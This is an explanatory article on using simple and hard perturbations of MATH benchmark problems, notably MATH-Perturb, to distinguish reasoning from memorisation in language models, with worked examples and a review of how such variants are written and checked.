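# Hard and simple perturbations of maths benchmark problems as a test of reasoning versus memorisation in language models

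## What the test is meant to find out

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from large collections of web pages, books and code. Researchers usually measure their mathematical ability with a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with known answers. When a model answers a published problem correctly, it may have worked the problem out, or it may be repeating an answer or a method that it picked up in training.

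Perturbation tests are meant to distinguish reasoning from memorisation. A researcher makes a small deliberate edit (a perturbation) to a published benchmark problem (the original problem) and checks whether the model can solve the result (a variant). A simple perturbation may change the answer but leaves the original solution method valid, while a hard perturbation makes that method fail. "Solution method" here means the steps that solve a problem and the conditions under which those steps are valid. "Hard" refers only to the change of method, so a hard variant may or may not be more difficult than the original problem. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) built what they describe in *MATH-Perturb* as the first benchmark of hard perturbations, along with a matching set of simple ones.

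### The MATH dataset

MATH-Perturb takes its original problems from MATH, a dataset of 12,500 problems from American high-school mathematics competitions. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) divides them into 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. The problems cover seven subjects (prealgebra, algebra, intermediate algebra, number theory, counting and probability, geometry, and precalculus) and are rated from 1 to 5 for difficulty. The opening questions of the AMC 8, a contest for younger pupils, are often level 1, while questions from the AIME, an invitational exam for high scorers, are level 5. Every problem has a worked solution and a single final answer in a fixed format, so a computer can mark a model's answer by comparing it with the stored one.

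Hendrycks and colleagues built the dataset to measure problem-solving rather than calculation. By problem-solving they mean studying a question, choosing suitable heuristics (rules of thumb) from the many that exist, and combining them into a solution. The models they tested in 2021 scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. A student who disliked mathematics and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad each spent an hour working by hand on a sample of 20 problems. The student got 8 right and the medallist got 18. Extrapolating from the models of the time, Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that a model would need around 10^35 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to reach 40%, which they called impractical.

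That forecast turned out to be wrong. On Vals AI's *MATH 500*, a leaderboard that uses 500 of the problems, Google's Gemini 3 Pro ranked first in January 2026 with 96.4%, and Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because scores have saturated. Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark* lists OpenAI's GPT-5 at 99.4% on its high reasoning setting, while Vals AI measured 96.0%. This 3.4-point gap between testers is larger than the 2.2 points that separate first place from tenth on the Vals AI list. Scores this high are little help in judging which model is better, let alone why.

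Models now write out their working before they answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that large models did better on arithmetic and other reasoning tasks when the prompt contained a few examples with the intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", written out. A later version, zero-shot chain-of-thought, replaces the examples with an instruction to reason step by step. Epoch AI uses a prompt of this kind in *MATH Level 5*, a test on the 1,324 hardest problems in the test split, and tells the model to put its answer on the last line.

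A model's written steps are weaker evidence of how it reached its answer than they seem. The marking does not take them into account, and a model can write out a memorised published solution as fluently as one it has just devised. The steps also need not match the computation inside the model. In *SHAPE of Thinking*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) accept this limit in their own analysis of models' written solutions to MATH-Perturb problems.

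### What a high score leaves open

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, compare the situation to two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through every question and the other by having access to the answer key beforehand. Telling the two cases apart is harder with a language model, because outsiders usually cannot inspect its training data.

Contamination is the presence of test problems, or near copies of them, in a model's training data. Many of the problems in MATH were on a public competition website before the dataset existed, so holding back its 5,000 test problems could not take them off the web. More copies have accumulated since. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, lists three ways that benchmark problems enter training data: web pages that quote them, artificial training data built from them, and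 public datasets that include them. The developers scanned their own data against 208 benchmarks and found matches in at most 0.026% of documents in any one source. But the scan cannot detect paraphrased or translated problems, so a low count does not show that the data is free of contamination.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) tested how much such disguised copies matter. They looked for "semantic duplicates", training items that are worded differently from a test item but would teach a model enough to solve it. No standard filter they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates of problems from two coding benchmarks. They then trained an open model, Olmo 3, on duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half and by about as much on the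 other half.

Stored answers cannot explain the second gain, since the model had not trained on duplicates of those items. It must have learned something about how problems of this type work. What it learned seems to have been narrow, because accuracy on a related benchmark stayed flat, though the model was close to guessing on that benchmark from the start, so the result is weak evidence. None of this work used MATH, but at least some models have clearly seen MATH problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each problem's text, completed 54.6% of a sample of 500 MATH problems word for word.

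### A stored answer, a stored method, and knowing which method fits

A sample problem from MATH illustrates the distinctions. Tom has six marbles: one red, one green, one blue, and three yellow ones that look exactly alike. The task is to count the different groups of two that he could pick. The published solution adds the 1 group in which both marbles are yellow to the 6 groups in which the marbles have different colours (the number of ways to choose two colours out of four), for a total of 7.

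A model might answer 7 because it has stored that answer, perhaps with the worked solution. Reproducing the stored answer or worked solution of one particular problem is called answer memorisation, and almost any change to the problem exposes it. Suppose Tom also owns a white marble. There is still 1 all-yellow pair, but there are now 10 pairs of different colours, so the answer is 11 instead of 7. This is a simple perturbation because the answer changes but the two-case method still works.

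Now go back to Tom's original marbles and change one word, so that Tom chooses groups of three. The two-case method gives 1 group that is all yellow and 4 groups of three different colours, 5 in total. The right answer is 8. Tom can also take two yellow marbles and one of another colour, in 3 ways, and the method has no case for that. With two marbles "all the same or all different" covers every possibility, and with three it does not. A model that answers 5 is showing method memorisation: it applies a learned method because the problem looks familiar, without checking that the method fits. To reach 8 it has to notice that a condition behind the old method has gone. (Both edits are illustrations and do not come from MATH-Perturb, which uses only level-5 problems.)

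It is reasonable for a model to have stored methods. Mathematicians have them too, and Hendrycks and colleagues supplied 7,500 training problems so that models could learn useful heuristics. Huang and colleagues describe a new form of memorisation, in which a model uses such methods without judging whether they apply. MATH was meant to measure something close to that judgement, since its makers defined problem-solving as choosing among heuristics.

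Reliance on a memorised method is also easy to miss with the usual checks. Angulo and colleagues recognise a kind of contamination in which the test item is new but its template is old. To check for it, they recommend choosing a set of edits in advance, such as new names, altered numbers or irrelevant extra clauses, and reporting scores with and without them. These simple perturbations would catch a model that depends on particular numbers or wording, but not one that uses the two-case method on every marble problem.

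### Three sets of problems

MATH-Perturb uses three sets of problems. Huang and colleagues took 279 level-5 problems from the training and test splits and wrote a simple and a hard variant of each. They kept the edits as small as they could so that both variants still resemble the original problem. Both variants have a different answer from the original, so a model that repeats a memorised answer to the original gets them wrong.

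The table sets out what should happen if a model relied on one thing only and made no slips along the way.

| What the model relies on | Original problems | Simple variants | Hard variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answers | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
| Stored methods, with no check that they fit | Correct | Correct | Wrong |
| Methods, with a check on which one fits | Correct | Correct | Correct, provided the model can find and carry out a method that works |

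The column for original problems has the same entry in every row, so the ordinary benchmark score cannot distinguish between a model that recalls stored answers, one that applies a method without checking that it fits, and one that checks. Simple variants separate the first model from the other two. Hard variants separate the second from the third, but they are not enough on their own because a model with only stored answers would fail them too.

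Huang and colleagues asked for hard variants that require harder problem-solving skills as well as a different method. All 18 models they tested scored lower on these variants than on the original problems. Some of that loss may come from a difficulty confound, in which a model fails a variant because the problem is harder and not because it misapplied a memorised method.

A real model may also fit different rows on different problems. It might have a stored answer to one famous contest problem, apply a rigid recipe to problems about marbles and use sound judgement on quadratic equations. Suppose that of 100 original problems a model gets 5 right from stored answers, 15 by methods it does not check and 70 by methods it does check, and fails the other 10. If it also fails every variant of those 10, it should score 90 on the original problems, 85 on the simple variants and 70 on the hard ones.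 The 5-point drop from the original problems to the simple variants then gives the share that rested on stored answers, and the further 15-point drop to the hard variants gives the share that rested on unchecked methods.

Actual scores are harder to separate into reasoning and memorisation. Models make careless errors on all three sets, extra difficulty widens the second gap, and a model sometimes solves a variant after failing the original problem. But the arithmetic still shows that we should expect an answer about how much a model relies on each, and on which problems.

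### Counterfactual tasks

Researchers were comparing familiar tasks with altered ones before MATH-Perturb. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of 11 tasks but kept the general reasoning procedure the same. They called the altered versions counterfactual tasks. Models had to add in base 9 instead of base 10, follow programs in a version of Python that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0, and judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. A model with a general grasp of addition should do about as well in base 9 as in base 10.

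A model might also fail because it had not understood the new rule, so Wu and colleagues added a simple comprehension check to each task. For base 9, they asked which number comes after a given one. The four models, including GPT-4, mostly did better than chance on the altered tasks but consistently worse than on the familiar ones. They did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, apparently because they had seen more of them in training. But performance on the familiar and altered versions also tended to rise and fall together, so some skill was carrying over. The researchers concluded that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum and can coexist.

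Huang and colleagues place their benchmark in this family of tests, but base-9 addition changes the rules and keeps the procedure, whereas a hard perturbation keeps the ordinary rules of mathematics and requires a different procedure. This brings the test closer to measuring whether a model can judge if a method fits a problem. However, a problem that can no longer be solved by its old method will often need a harder one. Wu and colleagues could at least aim for altered tasks of equal difficulty, though they conceded that this was not always possible and that an objective measure of difficulty may not exist. Someone also has to establish that the old method fails, which takes more work for most competition problems than for a simple counting problem.

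## Deciding whether an edit changes the solution method

Before a model is tested, someone has to judge whether the original solution method still works after each edit. Huang and colleagues gave their annotators two criteria. A simple variant may contain only non-essential changes, so the method still works. A hard variant needs a small but fundamental change, so the method no longer works. The hard variant must also require harder problem-solving skills, but this is best judged separately.

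### The usual edits

Most simple variants in MATH-Perturb differ from the original problem only in their numbers. In others, the annotators asked for a different but related quantity, added or removed constraints that don't affect the solution, or replaced a concept with its counterpart, such as the smallest value with the largest.

Hard edits vary more from problem to problem. One general strategy is to make the mathematical objects more complex, for instance by raising the degree of a polynomial. The equation x² − 5x + 6 = 0 factorises into (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0, so its solutions are 2 and 3. If the square becomes a cube, the left side is x³ − 5x + 6, which does not factorise over the whole numbers. Other hard edits relax a constraint so that the solution has to cover more cases, or remove a property that made the original problem manageable, such as symmetry or a factorisation.

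Annotators also made numbers too large for brute force. Suppose a problem asks what remainder 2^10 leaves on division by 7. (Neither this example nor the polynomial comes from MATH-Perturb.) A solver can work out that 2^10 is 1,024 and divide, which leaves 2. If the exponent is 1,001, the power is too large to multiply out by hand. But the remainders of successive powers of 2 repeat in the cycle 2, 4, 1, so the 1,001st remainder is 4. A solver who multiplied out the first time now needs a new method, while one who used the cycle only needs to substitute the new exponent.

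A solver with a computer can still get the answer by multiplying out. Huang and colleagues did not let models run code, because they found that a short brute-force program could solve many of the problems.

### A working definition

The two criteria do not define "the same method". A working definition, which does not come from Huang and colleagues, can start from the facts about a problem that must hold for a method's steps to give the right answer with a reasonable amount of work. An edit is simple if those facts still hold, and hard if they no longer all hold but some other method still solves the problem.

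Some researchers write down both the procedure and the conditions. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) propose a competition in which entrants use a model's internal workings to judge whether its correct answers are robust. They turn olympiad problems into templates, where the numbers become inputs and a short program computes the answer. One template comes from problem 480182 of AIMO 2, a round of the AI Mathematical Olympiad.

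In the problem, the bisector of angle B in triangle ABC meets side CA at X, and a circle passes through A, B and X. Y is the other point on the circle that is as far from C as X is. The line XY meets BC at E. The solver has to write BE as a fraction m/n in lowest terms and give m + n. The template takes the three side lengths as inputs, with CA longer than BC and BC more than twice AB.

The program has seven steps:

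1. Find CX from the angle bisector theorem, which gives BC × CA / (BC + AB).
2. Multiply CX by CA. The result is the "power" of C, and any line through C that cuts the circle twice gives the same product of distances.
3. Divide the power by BC to find where line BC meets the circle again.
4. Locate E. The line XY is the common chord of this circle and a circle centred on C, so E has equal power with respect to both.
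5. Subtract CE from BC to get BE.
6. Search for the fraction that matches BE, trying denominators up to 999.
7. Reduce the fraction and add its two parts.

With BC = 108, CA = 126 and AB = 39, the steps give BE = 702/49 and an answer of 751. Changing AB to 36 is a simple edit for this program, because both constraints still hold and the same steps give BE = 1215/97 and an answer of 1,312.

However, the written constraints do not quite match the conditions under which the solution works. A triangle with BC = 5, CA = 4 and AB = 3 breaks both constraints, but the steps still give the right length, 75/28. Conversely, if CA in the first triangle is lengthened from 126 to 127, both constraints hold, but the exact fraction has a denominator of 313,649. The program never tests that fraction, so it returns a wrong answer.

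A solver may also depend on a condition that is missing from the template. With sides of 108, 126 and 39, line BC happens to be tangent to the circle at B, so a solver who notices this can skip step 3 and still get 702/49. With AB = 36, the line crosses the circle, and the shortcut gives 405/32 instead of the correct 1215/97. Changing this one number is therefore a simple edit for the general program but a hard edit for the shortcut.

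### Three people in a row at a round table

Huang and colleagues print the next two original problems with their hard variants. The simple variants are constructed here for comparison.

Ten people sit at a round table, and three of them, chosen at random, give a presentation. What is the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats? The published solution counts groups of three without regard to order. There are 120 ways to choose 3 people from 10. Ten of these are blocks of neighbours, one for each person who could be in the middle, so the probability is 10/120 = 1/12.

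In a simple variant, eleven people sit at the table. There are now 165 possible groups and 11 blocks, so the probability is 11/165 = 1/15.

With n people, the same steps give 6/((n − 1)(n − 2)). They assume that the seats form a ring, that the order of the chosen people does not matter, and that there are at least four people. With only three people, the formula gives 3 instead of the correct probability of 1, because the method counts the one possible group three times, once for each member. Changing "ten" to "three" would therefore make the method fail but the problem easier. This is a hard edit under the working definition, but it would not meet MATH-Perturb's requirement for harder skills.

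In the hard variant from MATH-Perturb, the three people present in a specific order, and the task is to find the probability that the second presenter sits next to both the first and the third. It is no longer enough for the three to occupy neighbouring seats, because the second presenter has to be in the middle.

There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ways to choose three people in order. The second presenter can be any of the ten, and the two neighbours can speak in either order, so there are 20 favourable cases. The probability is 20/720 = 1/36. The published method, applied unchanged, gives 1/12 because it does not account for speaking order.

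### An equation with rounding

The second original problem uses the symbol ⌊x⌋, which means x rounded down to a whole number. It asks for all integers n such that

⌊n²/4⌋ − ⌊n/2⌋² = 2.

The published solution treats even and odd numbers separately. If n = 2m, both terms equal m² and the difference is 0, so no even number works. If n = 2m + 1, then n²/4 = m² + m + 1/4, which rounds down to m² + m. The other term is m², so the difference is m. This gives m = 2 and n = 5.

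Changing the right-hand side to 3 makes a simple variant. The same argument gives m = 3 and n = 7, and indeed ⌊49/4⌋ − ⌊7/2⌋² = 12 − 9 = 3.

Some other numbers would change the method. If the right-hand side were 0, the step that rules out even numbers would fail, because every even number would be a solution, along with n = 1. An annotator who changes a number therefore has to check that it plays no special part in the solution, and Huang and colleagues report that their annotators did this.

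The hard variant replaces 4 with 9 and 2 with 3 inside the rounding brackets, and asks for the smallest integer n such that

⌊n²/9⌋ − ⌊n/3⌋² = 2.

The solution now depends on the remainder when n is divided by 3 rather than on whether n is even or odd, so we can write n = 3k + r, where r is 0, 1 or 2.

- If r = 0, the difference is 0 and there is no solution.
- If r = 1, the difference is (6k + 1)/9 rounded down. For this to equal 2, (6k + 1)/9 must be at least 2 and less than 3, so k is 3 or 4 and n is 10 or 13.
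- If r = 2, the difference is (12k + 4)/9 rounded down. No whole number k puts this between 2 and 3.

The smallest solution is 10. A solver who carries over the old rule, that the difference equals the whole-number part of n divided by the divisor, would take k = 2 and r = 1 and answer 7, which fails because the left-hand side is 1 at n = 7.

### How finely to describe a method

A critic could accept all these calculations and still say that neither hard variant needs a new method. At the round table, the chance that the three presenters sit next to each other is 1/12. If they do, the chance that the second presenter is in the middle is 1/3. On this view, the variant only requires multiplying the old answer by 1/3, which gives 1/36.

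Similarly, *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (2026) lists adding a new variable or constant among poor strategies for making problems harder, on the grounds that the steps stay the same "just with an additional simple arithmetic operation".

The critic could describe the rounding problem in the same way, as dividing n by some number d and then checking each possible remainder. There are two remainders when d = 2 and three when d = 3. The same formula covers both cases. If n = dk + r, the difference is (2dkr + r²)/d² rounded down.

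This objection is stronger for the round table. Once the solver sees that order matters, the rest is a short calculation, so the variant mostly tests whether the solver notices the change. The method hardly changes for a solver who counted ordered groups from the beginning. Such a solver would find 60 favourable cases out of 720 in the original problem and 20 out of 720 in the variant.

The rounding problem changes more. In the original, the leftover 1/4 always disappears, leaving the equation m = 2. In the hard variant, the effect of rounding depends on k. The solver therefore has to work with an inequality, which may have two solutions or none, and the published solution contains no such step.

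Whether an edit is hard or simple therefore depends on how specifically one describes the method. No edit to the round-table problem is hard if the method is "count the favourable outcomes and divide by the total", because that describes how to solve every version. But "divide 10 by 120" solves only the original, so under that description even adding an eleventh guest would be a hard edit. *RIDE* (2025) uses a fairly general description. Its instructions for judging rewritten problems require the "core concept/skill" to stay the same while the difficulty stays level or rises. If the core skill is counting equally likely outcomes, the version with ordered presenters keeps it.

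A sensible compromise is to take the published solution, let its numbers vary, and find the first step that fails. In the round-table problem, that step is counting groups without regard to order. In the rounding problem, it is the split into even and odd numbers. This is still a convention, but it bases the label on a written solution that others can check. The label therefore describes the edit relative to that solution, and a model may have solved the original problem differently.

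A test of memorisation also depends on whether the old steps give a wrong answer when applied unchanged. They do in both hard variants, whichever description one prefers, so an answer of 1/12 to the question about ordered presenters is a warning sign, and some models did give it. A correct answer is harder to interpret. In the rounding problem, a solver who tries n = 1, 2, 3 and so on reaches 10 on the tenth attempt, without any argument about remainders.

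### Other ways to classify edits

Other benchmarks sort edits by different properties, and their categories do not correspond exactly to simple and hard. *GSM-Plus* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2024) contains eight variants of each of the 1,319 test questions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The paper illustrates all eight with a question about Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each, so she makes (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = $18. The last column of the table applies the working definition.

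| Edit type | Change to the question | Answer | Does the original method still work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical substitution | 20 eggs, 5 eaten, 6 used in baking, $3 each | $27 | Yes |
| Digit expansion | 1,600 eggs, 400 used in baking | $2,394 | Yes |
| Integer, decimal and fraction conversion | 3 becomes 1/4, and $2 becomes $2.50 | $29.375 | Yes, if 1/4 means part of one egg |
| Adding an operation | Janet also uses 2 eggs in a hair mask | $14 | Yes, with one more subtraction |
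| Reversing an operation | The question gives the $18 and asks for the price of an egg | $2 | Arguable, since division replaces multiplication |
| Problem understanding | New wording | $18 | Yes |
| Distractor insertion | Janet feeds 2 eggs to a parrot and a neighbour replaces them | $18 | Yes |
| Critical thinking | The number of eggs laid is missing | None | No, and no other method works either |

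Huang and colleagues place GSM-Plus among the benchmarks whose variants can be solved with the same steps as the originals. That is fair for most of these edits, but the question with the missing number can't be solved at all, and Li and colleagues want a model to point out the gap. Removing the number makes the old method unusable without creating a problem that another method can solve, so this edit is neither a simple nor a hard perturbation.

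In the table, changing only the numbers changes the answer from $18 to $27. *GSM-Plus-BN* (2026), a Bengali translation of the benchmark, is therefore wrong to describe all the edits as preserving the meaning and the correct answer.

*LPDS* and MATH-Perturb differ on whether reversing a question changes the solution method. Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026) used templates for engineering problems in *LPDS*. One input could determine whether a template asked for the greatest load a rod can take within an allowed stretch or for the stretch that a given load produces. They decided that such inputs change the structure of the solution, so they split the templates in two. MATH-Perturb counts a request for a related quantity as a simple edit. Both positions are defensible, since the two rod questions use the same physical relationship but solve it for different unknowns.

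Mondorf and colleagues also separate difficulty from method. Their variants stay inside a template, so the logic of the solution does not change, but they search for the names and numbers most likely to make a particular model fail. They estimate a variant's difficulty for that model from how far the model's response strays from its correct responses to other versions of the same problem. Such a variant can be hard to solve, but it is not a hard perturbation because the method stays the same. The table with three people is a hard perturbation even though it is easy to solve.

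*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) applies 13 reversible transformations to the text of AIME problems without changing their numbers, logic or answers. Some spell each word backwards or alternate the words of two problems, and others lay the text out in a zigzag grid. The prompt explains how to undo the transformation.

Golikov and colleagues argue that other edits make it hard to tell why a model failed. If the numbers change, a model may reason correctly but make an arithmetic mistake. If the logic becomes harder, the problem may be too hard for the model, which is the difficulty confound. Their own approach also has drawbacks. The model has to decode the text before solving the problem, and because the answer does not change, a model that decodes a familiar problem can still repeat a stored answer.

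*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) divides edits by whether they preserve meaning. Six families of edits should not change the answer: paraphrase, typing errors, format changes, irrelevant context, extra length and conflicting instructions. A seventh makes the question unanswerable, for example by removing information or adding an impossible premise, and the model should then refuse or flag the problem. The scheme does not cover hard perturbations, because they change the question's meaning but leave it answerable.

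A hard edit can change less text than a simple one, so Golsefid's description of MATH-Perturb as using two intensities of perturbation is misleading if it suggests that hard edits are larger versions of simple ones. Golsefid measures the size of an edit by how much of the character sequence changes. By that measure, changing "two" marbles to "three" is a tiny edit compared with a thorough paraphrase of the marble problem, but only the change of number makes the two-case method fail.

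## Writing and checking the variants

Annotators can start writing variants once they have a rule for telling simple edits from hard ones. Each variant needs clear wording and a correct stored answer, because a computer will mark the models' responses against the stored answer alone.

### From contest problem to triple

Huang and colleagues started from level-5 problems because the best models already scored above 90% on MATH as a whole. They drew on both the training and test splits. Developers can openly train on the training split, so a model has probably seen those problems with their solutions, but the test problems should be new to it. Tracking the splits separately lets researchers see whether models behave differently on them.

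Twelve annotators, all doctoral students, wrote the variants. Each had a mathematics degree, research experience in machine learning theory or a background in school mathematics competitions. The annotators double-checked their own work, and a second annotator independently checked every answer. The team also ran o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and went through every problem where its answer differed from the stored one.

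Discarding several annotations that failed these checks left 279 triples, each with an original problem and its two variants. The triples contain 558 new problems, or about 46 for each annotator. The training split provides 164 of the triples and the test split 115, close to the 60:40 ratio in MATH. Algebra has the most triples (79) and geometry the fewest (21).

A level-5 problem could be one of the 279 originals only if someone found a small edit that made its solution stop working, so the set is not a random sample of level-5 problems. Scores on the hard variants may not carry over to problems for which no such edit was found.

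### Small edits and new answers

Two further rules applied to both kinds of variant. The first was to change as little text as possible. A model is most likely to use a memorised method when a problem resembles one it was trained on, so a variant that looked new would be unlikely to reveal memorisation.

The second rule was that the answer had to change, so that a model could not score by recalling the original answer. This rules out pure paraphrases, which keep the original answer. It also catches some annotator mistakes. For example, anyone who ignored the speaking order in the hard round-table variant would have got 1/12, the original answer, and the unchanged answer would have revealed the mistake.

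The rule doesn't help if the variant itself is already in the training data. Some textbook or website may well contain the round-table problem with eleven people instead of ten. This is probably more likely for simple variants than for hard ones, since teachers often make new exercises by changing a number.

### Measuring how familiar a variant looks

Huang and colleagues measured closeness to the original problem in two ways. The first is edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. They divided it by the length of the original problem to make long and short problems comparable. Changing "Ten" to "Eleven" in the 191-character round-table problem takes 4 edits, so the normalised distance is about 0.02.

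The hard variant of that problem is 113 characters longer than the original because it must state who sits next to whom. Its normalised distance is therefore at least 0.59. Huang and colleagues describe the two kinds of edit as similar in size, but individual pairs can differ a lot.

The second measure compares content as well as spelling. It uses an embedding model, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, to convert each text into a long list of numbers called a vector. Texts with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is (u · v) / (|u| |v|), which equals 1 when they point the same way and falls as the angle between them grows.

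Huang and colleagues then used these similarities in a retrieval test. They took each variant, ranked all 279 original problems by similarity to it, and noted the rank r of the problem it came from. The mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1/r:

MRR = (1/N) × (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/r_N).

If the originals of four variants ranked 1st, 1st, 2nd and 4th, the MRR would be (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/4, or about 0.69. A perfect score is 1. The simple variants scored 0.995 and the hard variants 0.986. A variant loses at least half a point if its original ranks second or lower, so the right original ranked first for at least 276 of the 279 simple variants and at least 271 of the hard ones.

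The simple and hard variants need to look equally familiar because researchers will attribute the gap between their scores to the change of method. If the hard variants also looked stranger, a model might fail them because the wording did not cue the relevant mathematics. Strange wording might instead make a model check its method more carefully than usual, and the test would then understate method memorisation.

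An MRR near 1 is only modest evidence on this point. The 279 problems cover seven subjects, and a variant about a round table will still be closest to its original after heavy rewriting, because few of the other problems involve round tables. The full distributions of edit distance and cosine similarity, which Huang and colleagues also plot, are a better guide. But these only measure similarity between the texts or their embeddings, and the models under test may respond to other features.

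### Automating the work

Hand editing takes skilled people a long time, and once the variants are public, models can train on them as on any other benchmark. Researchers have tried several ways to automate the editing.

| Way of producing variants | Cost and scale | Typical error | Can it change the solution method? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand editing | Experts write and check each variant; 558 in MATH-Perturb | A slip in the answer | Yes |
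| Symbolic templates | Someone writes a template for each problem, which then yields any number of versions | Values that the program handles wrongly | No, unless a new value happens to break a condition |
| Numeric remapping by a model | About 17 seconds of computing per question on a fast server | Text that no longer matches the numbers | No |
| Free rewriting by a model | Training a rewriting model, then filtering and checking its output | Unsolvable questions and wrong answers | Yes, but without any guarantee |

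Symbolic templates, like the one for the triangle problem, use a program to compute each new answer. Huang and colleagues cite Functional-MATH, for which people rewrote MATH problems in this form by hand. Templates avoid arithmetic slips, but someone has to specify the permitted values correctly. The triangle template gave a wrong answer for one triangle that met both of the template's written constraints.

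Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026), in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, replaced the handwritten template with one that a language model derives from each question. They used GPT-OSS (120B), an open model from OpenAI, and ordinary code to check its work:

1. The model answers the original question, and only questions it gets right go forward.
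2. It writes the calculation as a formula with named quantities. Code checks that the original numbers give the original answer.
3. It lists which quantities may change and within what limits, such as "positive whole number".
4. It proposes new values, and code recomputes the answer from the formula.
5. It lists the exact phrases to replace. Code makes the replacements and leaves the rest of the text alone.
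6. Code audits the finished question for leftover phrases, missing numbers and garbled text.

One of their examples comes from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, so she sold 48 + 48/2 = 72 in total. The variant changes 48 to 30 and "half as many" to "a fifth as many", which gives 30 + 30/5 = 36. The limits in step 3 matter here because changing only "half" to "a fifth" would mean Natalia sold 9.6 clips in May.

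The fifth step causes the most trouble, because a question may mention the same quantity twice. Barker and colleagues cite a seating problem that refers to "a capacity of two people each" and later says that the remaining chairs "each had two people". Changing only one mention leaves a question that contradicts its stored answer.

Such errors are more likely in longer and more varied questions. The procedure kept 1,597 of 1,700 questions from MAWPS and 570 of 593 from MultiArith, two collections of mostly short and regular arithmetic problems, but only 732 of 1,885 from GSM8K. The GSM8K variants therefore come from questions that were easy to rewrite automatically, all of which GPT-OSS had answered correctly in their original form.

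Some flaws still get through. One published variant has "$3 place settings ($12 each to rent)" on every table, and its stored answer of $4,350 is correct only if the reader ignores the first dollar sign. Step 2 can also carry over a flaw in the original question. Another example is about how far Mrs. Hilt walks if she goes to a water fountain 25 feet away 5 times. The stored answer, 125 feet, leaves out the walk back. The original answer did too, so code that tests a formula against it can't detect the flaw.

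Numeric remapping keeps the formula fixed, so it can only change the numbers. *RIDE* gives a model much more freedom. Its rewriting model, RIDE-8B, takes a question and its answer and returns a new question with a full solution and an answer. The developers first trained it on 2,000 rewrites by GPT-5-mini. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces attempts and training favours those with higher scores. Half of each score reflected the estimated difficulty of the new question, and the other half came from GPT-5-mini's check of whether the rewrite was correct.

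This training barely improved the correctness of the rewrites. GPT-5 judged 42.5% of RIDE-8B's rewrites to be correct, compared with 40% for Qwen3-8B, the model it was built from. *RIDE* criticises rule-based edits for often producing ill-posed questions, yet more than half of its own model's unfiltered rewrites failed GPT-5's correctness check. The developers used GPT-5 to discard faulty rewrites and then had people check the answers, which produced two benchmarks based on 70 contest questions.

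Using a model to filter questions can also favour that model. If a question is removed because GPT-5's answer differs from the stored one, GPT-5 avoids a question it would have been marked wrong on. The developers then tested GPT-5 on the remaining questions.

RIDE-8B can change the method a problem requires, since its rewrites include new constraints, extra steps and different targets. But more than 60% of the rewritten contest questions combine two or more kinds of change, often a new wording and a new constraint. Nobody sorted them by whether the original method still works, so a lower score cannot be attributed to a change of method. Hand editing is still the most dependable way to make a matched pair of simple and hard variants. A model could draft candidates for both, but a person would still have to compare each draft with the original solution.

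### Unclear questions and multiple answers

*RIDE* prints a rewrite from its training data that shows how wording can go wrong. In the original question, someone draws at random from a bag of 100 different marbles, "10 marbles at a time" and "with replacement", and the solver has to find how many draws give a 95% chance of having seen them all. The stored answer, 76, is right if each marble goes back before the next comes out. If ten marbles come out together and then go back, the exact answer is 72.

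The rewrite specifies that ten come out together and raises the target to 99%. It also tells the solver to use an approximation and a cautious bound, which lead to the condition 100 × e^(−n/10) ≤ 0.01 and the stored answer of 93. The exact calculation gives 88 as the smallest number of draws. (*RIDE* gives neither 72 nor 88.) If a model ignored the instruction and calculated exactly, the computer would mark its answer of 88 wrong. That is a failure to follow instructions, but it would look the same in the scores as a mathematical error.

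A related problem is that a variant can have several valid answers. The hard rounding variant has two solutions, 10 and 13, where the original had one, so its question asks for the smallest to leave a single answer to mark. This wording is a second change from the original, and a model can do the new mathematics correctly but lose the point because it overlooks the word "smallest" and lists both numbers.

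### Wrong answer keys

A wrong stored answer does more harm in a perturbation test than in an ordinary benchmark. Errors are likely to be more common in the new variants than in MATH, where people have had years to find them. Suppose 14 of the 279 hard variants had wrong stored answers and the original problems had none. A model that solved every problem correctly would score 5 percentage points lower on the hard variants, and a researcher might take the difference as evidence of memorisation.

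The check against o1-mini gives some protection against wrong answer keys. In the published results, o1-mini missed 14 simple and 60 hard variants. If the check used the same responses, the team re-examined all 74 and confirmed the stored answer each time. Wrong keys are therefore unlikely to explain o1-mini's own drop on the hard variants.

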